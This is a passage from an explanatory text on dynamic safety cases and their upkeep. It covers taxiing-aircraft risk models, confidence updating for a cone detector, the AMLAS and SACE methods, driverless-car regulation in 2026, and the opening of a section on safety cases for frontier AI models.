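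Denney and Pai draw this as a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers in between. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without a crosswind. It includes two causes, a controller malfunction and runway markings that the camera cannot see. Runtime monitoring, redundancy and two kinds of failover (disengaging a controller or a neural network that is no longer reliable) are meant to prevent the hazard. If they fail, emergency braking should stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway.

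The example target is a runway excursion probability of 10⁻⁶ per taxi operation, which becomes the indicator "no more than one runway excursion in 1,000,000 taxi operations". Engineers can also express the exposure in hours. If an average taxi operation takes 12 minutes, a million operations take 200,000 hours.

Suppose that 10% of taxi operations take place in the wet, dark conditions shown in the diagram. A million operations then include 100,000 in those conditions, so Denney and Pai change the indicator for this context to no more than one excursion in 100,000 operations.

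This calculation gives one context the entire allowance. If ten contexts of equal size each had one excursion in 100,000 operations, the fleet would have ten per million, ten times the target. A proportional split would give the wet, dark context a tenth of the allowance, or one excursion per million operations in that context. A project might have good reasons to allow more risk in difficult conditions and less elsewhere, but its safety case should record the split.

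Engineers also need to know which context each operation belongs to. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learned components, notes that it may be uncertain whether conditions count as rain or night. If the software classifies some wet operations as dry, the rates for both contexts will be misleading.

### How much a quiet record proves

If the true probability of an excursion were exactly 10⁻⁶, the chance of completing n independent operations without one would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. To support the target with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

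n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3,000,000

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making eight taxi operations a day, would take just over ten years to reach this number. If one excursion occurred, the fleet would need about 4.7 million operations in total. Supporting the proportional target for the wet, dark context would take 3 million operations in those conditions, and therefore 30 million overall.

Shorter periods without an excursion are very weak evidence that an aircraft meets the target. An aircraft that exactly meets it has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 operations without an excursion, and one with ten times the risk still has a 90% chance.

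The calculation also assumes that nothing changes for ten years, but the software will probably be updated many times. Applying the old record to updated software requires an argument that the update did not affect steering or braking. For these reasons, it makes more sense to monitor the barriers. They fail far more often than aircraft leave the runway, so changes in their failure rate show up sooner.

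### Practical drift

A record without accidents can lead operators to make a system less safe. Suppose an airport wants to move more aircraft along a runway. The operator lets the neural network steer for longer before disengaging it, no aircraft runs off the side, and the new setting becomes normal. Later the operator also delays emergency braking. Each change improves the service and seems harmless, but together they use up the safety margin. This is practical drift, a gradual departure of real operations from the approved level of risk. It comes from changes in how people run the system. Denney and Pai distinguish it from changes in the environment, such as worse weather.

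Accident-free operation hides practical drift, but barrier data can reveal it if engineers keep measuring against the original requirement. In the example, the neural network now disengages later than the safety case requires, so each late disengagement still counts as a failure. If the operator changed the definition of failure to match the new practice, these failures would disappear from the data.

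Denney and Pai illustrate the revision with invented figures. Before release, engineers test the perception failover barrier 32 times and it fails eight times, so its estimated reliability is 24/32, or 75%. The indicator's limit is two failures in ten operations, but after the change there are four.

To combine the old and new evidence, they use Bayesian updating. With the probability distributions they chose, this amounts to adding the counts:

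| Quantity | Before release | New data | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier works | 24 of 32 (75%) | 6 of 10 | 30 of 42 (71.4%) |
| Markings not visible | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 10 | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |

With both revised estimates, the bow-tie model puts the probability of a runway excursion at 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, up from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio of the two is 1.49, an increase of about half, but the risk stays in the same broad category of the risk matrix. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the original. Denney and Pai judge that this violates the target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Plotting the ratio over time would show whether the risk was gradually rising.

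The example explains the method well, but a real project would need to correct several of its numbers. The starting estimate of 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ is above both the target of 10⁻⁶ and the looser 10⁻⁵ for this context. Denney and Pai assume that the approved risk category meets the target. The ratio therefore shows how the risk has changed, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with.

The data also omit how often the barrier was needed. The barrier's row counts the six operations without a failure as successes, as if the markings had been invisible all ten times, but the row for the markings records only four. If four is right, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and its revised reliability is 24/36, or 67%. If ten is right, the markings were invisible in 20 of 210 operations, or 9.5%. The risk from invisible markings is the probability that they are invisible multiplied by the probability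 that the barrier fails. It rises by a factor of 1.8 if four is right and 2.2 if ten is right, compared with 1.5 in the example. An indicator for a barrier should therefore count how often the barrier is needed as well as how often it fails.

Ten operations are also too few for a reliable alarm. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would exceed the limit of two failures in 47% of ten-operation samples, while one that had deteriorated to 60% would stay within the limit in 17%. A larger sample would make both errors less common but delay the warning.

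Updating thresholds automatically can loosen them as the system gets worse. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues calculate the next limit from the revised probability. If markings are estimated to be invisible in 5% of operations, the limit for the next 100 operations is five such operations. After unfavourable data raise the estimate to 6.7%, the limit becomes seven. This is practical drift in the safety case itself. Engineers can prevent it by also checking the overall risk against a fixed target, as Denney and colleagues do.

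Adding counts also makes the estimate slow to reflect sudden change. If the markings were invisible in only 5% of operations, a sample of ten operations would include four or more such cases about once in a thousand times. Something has probably changed on the runway, but the revised estimate rises only from 5% to 6.7% because the 200 older observations outweigh the ten new ones.

### Confidence in a cone detector

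Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, designed an update rule that responds faster to unfavourable evidence. Their example is the neural network that detects traffic cones within a car function for recognising motorway construction zones.

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with uncertain opinions. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the formulas are:

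- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a standard setting that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks. Three observations for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. In tests before release, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives:

- belief = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 = 0.9558
- disbelief = 106 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0434
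- uncertainty = 2 ÷ 2,442 = 0.0008

The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, but the formula doesn't account for whether the test images were representative. Herd and colleagues therefore added some uncertainty by hand, which the calculations below omit.

In operation, the software examines video in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The software uses the same formulas to turn each window into an opinion, then combines it with the existing opinion about the claim. It then transfers some belief to disbelief if the window contained violations.

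A clean window adds ten favourable observations and raises belief from 0.9558 to 0.9560. Suppose the next window has three violations. Its own opinion is a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. Adding its counts lowers belief in the claim only to 0.9549. The extra penalty is much larger. The paper describes it in words and takes the exact operator from earlier work, but on the simplest reading the window's disbelief of 0.25 moves a quarter of the remaining belief to disbelief:

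| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After a clean window | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| After three violations, adding counts only | 0.9549 | 0.0443 | 0.0008 |
| After three violations, with the penalty | 0.7162 | 0.2830 | 0.0008 |

On these figures, belief would take about 1,300 clean windows to recover. The uncertainty that Herd and colleagues added by hand would speed up the recovery by giving new windows more weight.

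They tested the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones were hiding them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, ending lower than it started but with less uncertainty. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. After a short night-time stretch, considerable uncertainty remained because there were too few observations. The rule behaved as its designers intended, but the simulation did not test whether a drop in belief predicts danger on a real road.

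Ordinary Bayesian updating only adds the counts. Herd and colleagues go further because a violation may call for immediate action, while the absence of violations is only weak evidence that builds up slowly. This is reasonable for an alarm, but the result no longer estimates how well the detector works. A manager could misread a figure of 72% after three bad frames as showing that the detector now finds only 72% of cones. It would be clearer to show the estimated detection rate and the alarm level separately.

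The definition of a violation is a more serious problem. A detector that missed two in every five cones would never reach the 50% limit, so each window would raise belief in a claim that rests on a detection rate of 95.66%. Frames without cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. A better monitor would ignore those frames and use a limit closer to the rate in the claim.

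The simulator also provides the position of every cone. On a real road, the operator would need another way to find missed cones, such as comparing the camera with another sensor or having people label a sample of the video. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds and collecting accurate data may take a lot of work. They also assume that windows are independent, although a parked lorry could hide the same cones in several consecutive windows.

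### Reopening a claim

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose reopening a claim when confidence in it drops, much as an administrator might reopen an entry in a hazard log. Each claim in their GSN diagram can have two kinds of monitor. An assumption monitor checks something the design relied on, such as how a sensor behaves. A confidence monitor tracks a score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 in their example.

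For the cone detector, the choice of update rule can determine whether a claim is opened for review. Belief in the claim starts at 0.9558. With a threshold of 0.95, three violations would leave the claim open for review under Herd and colleagues' rule, but adding the counts alone would leave it closed.

The reopened claim links to the monitor's log and includes an estimate of the work needed to produce new evidence. Engineers then classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which to deal with first. Software can repeat checks that take little effort, while people review complex or high-stakes claims. When new evidence is ready, the claim gets a new version number and a label showing that evidence has been provided.

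The paper applies this to a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points, slows down if radiation passes one limit, and stops if it passes a higher one. A mathematical model of the mission includes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so the chance over four moves is at most 3.9%. If records from the real robot showed a 2% chance per move, that maximum would rise to 7.8%, and any claim based on the original figure would have to be reopened.

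So far the researchers have built only the part that works before release, a plug-in that reruns one of the analyses and regenerates its branch of the argument whenever engineers change the properties it checks. The monitors and the reopening of claims remain future work. Practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce across the field, according to Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people.

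### Can a confidence score mislead?

A confidence score such as 0.9558 looks more exact than the judgement behind it. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past projects. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

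According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby expect this criticism not to apply to their own method, Assurance 2.0, partly because it gives numbers a smaller role. They argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the method, Assurance 2.0 calculates doubt only for arguments that people have already judged sound. The results are used to find the weaker parts of an argument and assess the remaining risks, but people make the overall decision.

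A simple calculation supports this restraint. In the slides, the doubt about the top claim is normally the sum of the doubts about the evidence. With 30 items of evidence and a 2% doubt about each, the total is 60%. If the doubts were independent, it would be 45%. Neither figure helps much in deciding whether to release the system, since almost any large safety case would look bad. But if one item had a doubt of 20%, engineers could use the calculation to see where to work next.

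Denney and colleagues take a similar view, writing on their slides that the goal is "insight, not numbers". Denney and Pai accept that people may distrust calculated probabilities for very rare events. They see the risk ratio as a partial answer because it measures change in risk instead of absolute risk. The ratio helps only if the model contains the right causes. If a burst tyre can also push an aircraft off the runway and the diagram omits this, the ratio will not reflect any added risk from worn tyres.

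The objection is weaker against measured rates than against confidence scores. Another engineer can check a count of failed disengagements against the recordings, but nobody can check in the same way whether confidence in an argument is really 0.95. However, the newer work still relies on invented figures in the taxiing example and a few simulated scenes for the cone detector, which is the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway criticised. A stronger test would be to replay several years of operating data from a real fleet, hide the later incidents from the software, and check whether its scores fell more often before those incidents than before uneventful periods.

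### What software may change and what people must approve

Dynamic safety cases need a clear limit on what software can change by itself. Denney and Pai expect it to make some changes automatically and create tasks for people where a change needs attention. A cautious way to draw the line is to let software reduce confidence or restrict the system, but require a person to restore confidence or relax a restriction:

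| Software may do this alone | A named person must approve this |
|---|---|
| Collect data and recalculate rates | Change what counts as a failure |
| Report that an indicator is in breach | Dismiss the breach as a false alarm |
| Reopen a claim | Close it again |
| Apply a restriction that engineers have already analysed | Lift the restriction |
| Raise the estimated risk | Accept the higher risk or loosen a threshold |
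| Suggest a change to the argument | Put the change into a new baseline |

Under this division, someone would have to sign off on raising the limit for invisible runway markings from five cases to seven, and explain why the higher number was acceptable. The live record should also stay separate from the baseline. Each automatic change needs its own version that records the time, the monitor and the data that caused the change.

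Herd and colleagues suggest that fleet managers watch trends and act on them, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries and a record of how the company handled each breach. To stop claims from opening and closing repeatedly, they also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence has lasted for a set time or number of observations. Waiting is sensible for gradual trends, but a door that opens while the vehicle is moving at speed should trigger action the first time.

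Denney and colleagues' slides offer guidance for decisions between missions. In simplified form:

| Causes and barriers | Overall risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| As expected or better | The same or lower | Keep the design, which may be more cautious than necessary |
| As expected or better | Higher, but within the target | Look for what the design has left out |
| Worse than expected | Higher, but within the target | Improve the barriers or accept the risk |
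| Any | Above the target | Treat the design as unsafe, reassess it and, in most cases, stop operating |

If every known cause and barrier performs as expected but the risk still rises, as in the second row, the safety case is probably missing a hazard or a cause. No monitor exists for an unidentified hazard or cause, so an engineer has to find it.

Even automatic restrictions need a hazard analysis. An aircraft that stops on an active runway because it has lost sight of the centre line may be in the path of another that is landing. On the train, a rule that kept the doors locked whenever the speed sensor looked unreliable would make a door less likely to open at speed (H-01) but passengers more likely to be trapped in an emergency (H-02). Having the guard check that the train has stopped avoids that trade-off, but only if there is a guard on board.

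## Systems with machine-learned components, 2018 to 2026

The taxiing aircraft and the cone detector both rely on neural networks. Developers collect images, label each with the right answer, and run a training program that adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes out the network's behaviour line by line, so a reviewer has no detailed specification to compare it with and cannot tell from the weights what the network will do.

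Integrity levels do not fit machine-learned software well. The usual standards list development measures for each level in tables. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that these tables were designed for hand-written programs. Adding rows for machine learning would not solve the problem, because the target at the strictest level is one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses, while common image classifiers get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong. Adler and Klaes therefore propose that engineers argue in an assurance case that the measures they chose are enough for their system.

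### Data, labels and weights as artefacts

Because training data serves much of the purpose of a specification, it needs an identifier and a version, as do the labels, the weights and the test images. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give an example from eye disease that shows why labels need their own version. One model's errors fell by 30% when researchers had three specialists agree on each label instead of taking their majority vote. A reported error rate is therefore specific to a set of labels as well as a model.

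The make-up of a dataset matters too. The developers of a model for detecting acute kidney failure trained it on records that were 93.6% from men, although hospitals would use it for women as well. Its overall accuracy could look excellent and still be a poor measure of how well it worked for women, who would be half the patients.

The limits of intended use are also an artefact, and they can change without any work on the software. If a developer trained a diagnostic model on images from three types of X-ray machine, a hospital that starts using it with a fourth type is outside those limits. The weights are the same, but the evidence no longer covers the hospital's use of the model.

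### AMLAS, from requirement to working component

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for one learned component. Its six stages run alongside development and involve 34 artefacts, labelled A to HH. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, written in GSN.

| Stage | Main outputs besides the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system safety requirements that the component has to meet (E) |
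| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model (H), and the results of checking them (J) |
| 3. Data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M), three datasets (N, O, P), a log of how the team made them (Q), validation results (S) |
| 4. Learning | The model (V), a log of design decisions (U), internal test results (X) |
| 5. Verification | Independent results (Z) and a log of how the testers got them (AA) |
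| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors (DD), and test results for the whole system (FF) |

The guidance illustrates these stages with a pedestrian detector. The system-level requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component identifies the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. A network can't be trained directly on that requirement, so stage 2 turns it into measurable targets. The model has to detect people with at least 93% accuracy and place them within five pixels of their true position, over a defined range of lighting and whatever their pose. Stage 3 turns these targets into requirements for the images, such as a camera position like the car's and a rule that labellers mark the edge of the pedestrian nearest the road.

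Each translation can introduce an error. For instance, a five-pixel tolerance covers more road when the pedestrian is farther away, so a reviewer should ask whether it is good enough at 50 metres. If each number is linked back to the system requirement, the reviewer at least knows which number to question.

Checking that the data is complete takes a lot of work. In another of the guidance's examples, a detector has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team might count its pictures and find that it has none of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. It can then collect one or record why the gap is acceptable.

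Developers train models on the first of the three datasets and try out candidate models on the second. They do not see the third, the verification data, because a network can learn to get particular images right without getting better at that type of scene. The people who assemble the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

The rest of the system can make up for some of the model's errors. In one example, a detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car goes by the majority result over several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But whatever causes an error in one frame often persists in the next, as with the hidden traffic cones, so the real figure could be much closer to 80%.

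AMLAS requires teams to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that teams can follow the method, but not that it reduces the number of dangerous faults in their systems. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues place large language models outside its main scope.

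*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case that follows AMLAS. SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians. Its developers tested it in a simulator, and the safety claim applies only to simulated roads. The case is useful because outsiders can see a completed example of every kind of artefact.

### Retraining a pedestrian detector

This example is invented, except for the 93% requirement. A self-driving car uses version M-4 of a pedestrian detector, which must find at least 93% of the people in each of several groups. Recordings from the road show that it often misses adults under umbrellas. The data requirements already called for images of such adults, but the training set included very few. The developers add 20,000 images and train M-5, while the hazards, requirements and braking code stay the same.

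When the train's door interlock got new software, an engineer could read the supplier's notes and argue that new wording on the fault display did not affect the locks. Engineers can't argue this way about a retrained network, because retraining can alter every weight and nobody can identify a part of the network that adding the umbrellas did not affect. In the change analysis, they have to treat the whole network as new and look for things to keep outside it.

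| Artefact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard record, safety requirements | Keep | Hitting a pedestrian is as dangerous as before |
| Limits of use (town roads in daylight) | Keep | The new images fall within them |
| Training images and labels | Check the new ones and the balance of the whole set | The old images are the same, but they make up a smaller share |
| Hidden verification images | Keep, after a search for copies among the new training images | A copied image would make M-5 look better than it is |
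| Test results and mathematical proofs about the network | Repeat all of them | They describe M-4's weights |
| Log of expected errors | Revise | M-5 may make different mistakes |
| Monitor that flags unfamiliar images | Recalibrate | What counts as unfamiliar depends on the training data |
| Timing tests | Spot-check | M-5 is the same size and runs on the same computer |
| Braking tests with the detector installed | Repeat | The car brakes on the detector's output |
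| Fault tree for the brake hardware | Keep | It contains no software |
| M-4's old results | Keep in M-4's baseline | Cars on the road still use M-4 |

Software can find most of the outdated results by comparing versions, as Jaradat and Graydon proposed, if each result is recorded with the exact weights, images and labels used to produce it.

Meanwhile the test team, which works separately from the developers, adds 400 pictures of adults with umbrellas to the hidden images and runs both versions:

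| Group | People in the images | M-4 found | M-5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with umbrellas | 400 | 280 (70%) | 384 (96%) |
| Children | 500 | 475 (95%) | 450 (90%) |
| Other adults | 9,100 | 8,695 (95.5%) | 8,746 (96.1%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,450 (94.5%) | 9,580 (95.8%) |

M-5 misses twice as many children, although the average went up and the umbrella problem is gone. A team that looked only at the bottom row would have released it. The extra misses are unlikely to be due to chance. If M-5 really found 93% of children, a result of 450 or fewer would come up less than once in a hundred tests.

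The same table shows that the claim about M-4 is also false. M-4 is still on the road, so the operator has to respond before a better model is ready, perhaps by keeping the cars parked when it rains. The developers then add more pictures of children and train M-6. The test team should collect new pictures of children for that version, because the developers know what went wrong and may have tuned M-6 to the old ones, even unintentionally.

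### SACE and the links between the two methods

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that somebody has already given to the component. Its companion, SACE, produces requirements for the system and its subsystems. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages:

| Stage | What the engineers produce |
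|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A model of where and when the system may act by itself, and the scenarios it will meet there |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combinations of a scenario, the state of the surroundings and a decision that could cause harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A specification of safe behaviour that deals with those scenarios |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design |
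| 5. Design | A design for each level, with reasons |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The new failures that the design could introduce, and what to do about them |
| 7. Operation out of context | How the system recognises the edge of its permitted context, and what it does beyond it |
| 8. Verification | A test strategy and its results |

The model in stage 1 has to be detailed enough to reveal differences that matter for safety. An office robot that finds its way by laser may not detect a translucent door, so the model has to include the door's material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the model should separate children from adults. If the developers of M-5 had listed only "people", their test results might have had no row for children. But extra detail multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse, so they can't split every category.

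SACE and AMLAS connect where a subsystem requirement becomes a requirement for a learned component. AMLAS takes its description of the environment from SACE's operating context, and errors found during AMLAS may lead engineers to revisit the hazardous scenarios. A project that uses both has to be careful with identifiers, because each method assigns its own letters to artefacts. Artefact H, for example, is the model's safety requirements in AMLAS but the argument about the operating context in SACE. Version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, also renamed artefacts in the verification stage, so a safety case should record which version it follows.

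SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", which may be the hardest part for a self-driving car. It also covers only work before release. AMLAS requires engineers to monitor key assumptions in service. For example, if a car's detector is meant only for daylight, the car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. However, AMLAS leaves the full argument about behaviour in service to other guidance.

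### Upkeep under UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, the standard that requires safety performance indicators, fills much of this gap. First published in 2020, it covers the product's whole life, including maintenance and software updates. The company must identify which parts of the safety case a change affects, use incidents and other field experience to update the case, and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and no required driving test, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different risks.

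In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full international standard. It complements one standard about faults in vehicle electronics and another about systems that cause harm without any fault, such as when a camera cannot see well enough. Developers following it have to write an assurance argument for the AI, manage datasets through their own lifecycle, and plan post-release measures. For M-5, following either document would mean analysing the effects of the retraining before any car received the new weights.

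### Rules for self-driving vehicles in late 2026

Neither document is law in itself. The largest legal change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

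Both texts require a safety case. Japan's representative explained at a meeting in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence, and must later report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Auditors check the safety management system, which must cover the driving system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026).

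A guidance document will partly determine how much evidence is enough, and experts were still restructuring it for a meeting in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Some definitions are also unsettled. One expert proposed in May that "other road user" should include animals, and others wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. If the definition changes, manufacturers may have to revise hazard lists, training data and tests for cars already on the road.

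A UN official told Xinhua that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States have all endorsed the global rules for driverless vehicles (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). Endorsement does not put the same duties into every country's law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles apply when officials authorise a vehicle and when they monitor it in use. The Act sets the level of safety but leaves much of the detail, including the form of the evidence, to later regulations. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

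**China** published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers vehicles that drive themselves in some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the industry ministry had said the standard would build on the global text and add more detailed technical requirements. A safety case requirement is therefore likely but not confirmed. An English summary of the standard uses the phrase "safety case condition", but to mean a situation in which the car must stop safely or leave its lane. Chinese manufacturers also have to file software updates with the authorities.

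**The United States** helped write the global text. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can demand crash reports and recalls. The global text would bind these manufacturers only after the government adopted it through its own rulemaking. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the text as a framework for signatories that avoids any single measure of performance.

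Some American companies have published safety cases without waiting for a rule that requires them. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, released the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. The claims beneath it cover normal driving, faults, misuse and the company's trustworthiness. Another, about upkeep, is that Aurora evaluates and resolves every safety issue it identifies. The outline shows outsiders what the company thinks it has to prove, but doesn't include the evidence they would need to judge whether it has done so.

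### When the road contradicts the safety argument

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

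Pulling over is normally safe because it takes a stopped car out of traffic, so a safety case could easily treat it as a control. The accident showed that it becomes a hazard when somebody is under the car. In SACE's terms, pulling over was the right decision in most scenarios but dangerous in one that the car failed to recognise. Better detection of pedestrians ahead would not have fixed this, so the engineers had to revise the claim about what the car should do after a collision.

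A smaller case is closer to the umbrella example. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an odd angle. A car operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated its software and then recalled the earlier version, which had been in 444 cars. Cars with the same software share the same mistakes, so one crash that contradicts a safety claim puts that claim in doubt for the whole fleet.

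### Clinical safety in the NHS

England's National Health Service has two clinical risk standards, which have been central to compliance for years, according to the consultancy blog 8fold Governance's *Expert insights*. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use, such as a hospital. Both organisations must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. The standards were written for health software in general, so they do not explain what a good dataset looks like, but AMLAS can supply that guidance.

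The division suits learned components because the manufacturer and the hospital know different things. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues use as an example, a model for eye disease classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. The manufacturer could include this result in its report, although it shows only that the model made one kind of error less often than one specialist. The hospital has to find out whether its scanners and patients resemble those in the study, and whether a clinician will check the results. If the manufacturer retrains the model, both organisations need to review their hazard logs. The hospital's log may contain a control, such as a second reading of borderline scans, that was based on the old model's weaknesses.

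### A framework for American defence

Data can go out of date quickly in a war because an enemy has reason to change what the sensors detect. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-phase process for the US Department of Defense. In the first phase, a project defines its claims and writes an assurance plan. In the second, it tests and improves the system until the people responsible accept the assurance case. The third lasts as long as the system is in use.

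The plan for the third phase has to exist before anyone fields the system. It covers monitoring for signs that incoming data has drifted from the training data, as well as operator reports, incidents and new regulations. Retraining counts as a system modification, so somebody has to request and review it, and the project has to check that every deployed unit runs the right version. The project also reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever it identifies an unexpected risk.

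The framework is meant to bring safety, security, legal and performance reviews into one argument. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can miss a shared problem. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts while a security team checks its software for ordinary weaknesses, and neither considers that a sticker on a wall could fool the camera and make the robot move dangerously. In a single assurance case, the claim about safe movement would depend on a claim about the camera, and both claims would need evidence.

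The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and assigns no roles, so a project could complete every step to a low standard. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that projects need more detail before they can apply it.

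## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, AI companies and government institutes began adapting safety cases to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. A pedestrian detector has one task, and its safety case can specify the roads, lighting and camera for which its claims hold. A general-purpose model is harder to cover because it can draft a contract, write software or operate other programs as an agent, and its developer learns what it can do mainly by testing it after training.

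### Why developers and governments took them up

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, increasingly need to explain why their systems are safe enough. It argued that safety cases could help with both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. The approach suits a field where fixed tests quickly go out of date, because each developer has to make an argument that fits its own model.

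In the same year, Britain's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on safety cases. It worked with two frontier companies and several research groups on "sketches", outlines of possible arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. *After Mythos*, a 2026 paper by the American policy group ARI, says these commitments vary considerably between companies and proposes making safety cases a core part of the rules for the most powerful models.

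Many of these arguments are either inability arguments or control arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause a certain harm. This argument fails if the tests miss a capability. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. This argument fails if the safeguards work less well than the developer believes.

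### What is hard to carry over

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and explained why the older methods fit these models poorly. One reason is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Its behaviour depends on the instructions, documents and tools that people give it, so the same model may be safe in one product and dangerous in another. The claim "the model is safe" lacks the kind of limits set on the claim about the train's interlock, which applied to one class of train running software 2.1.

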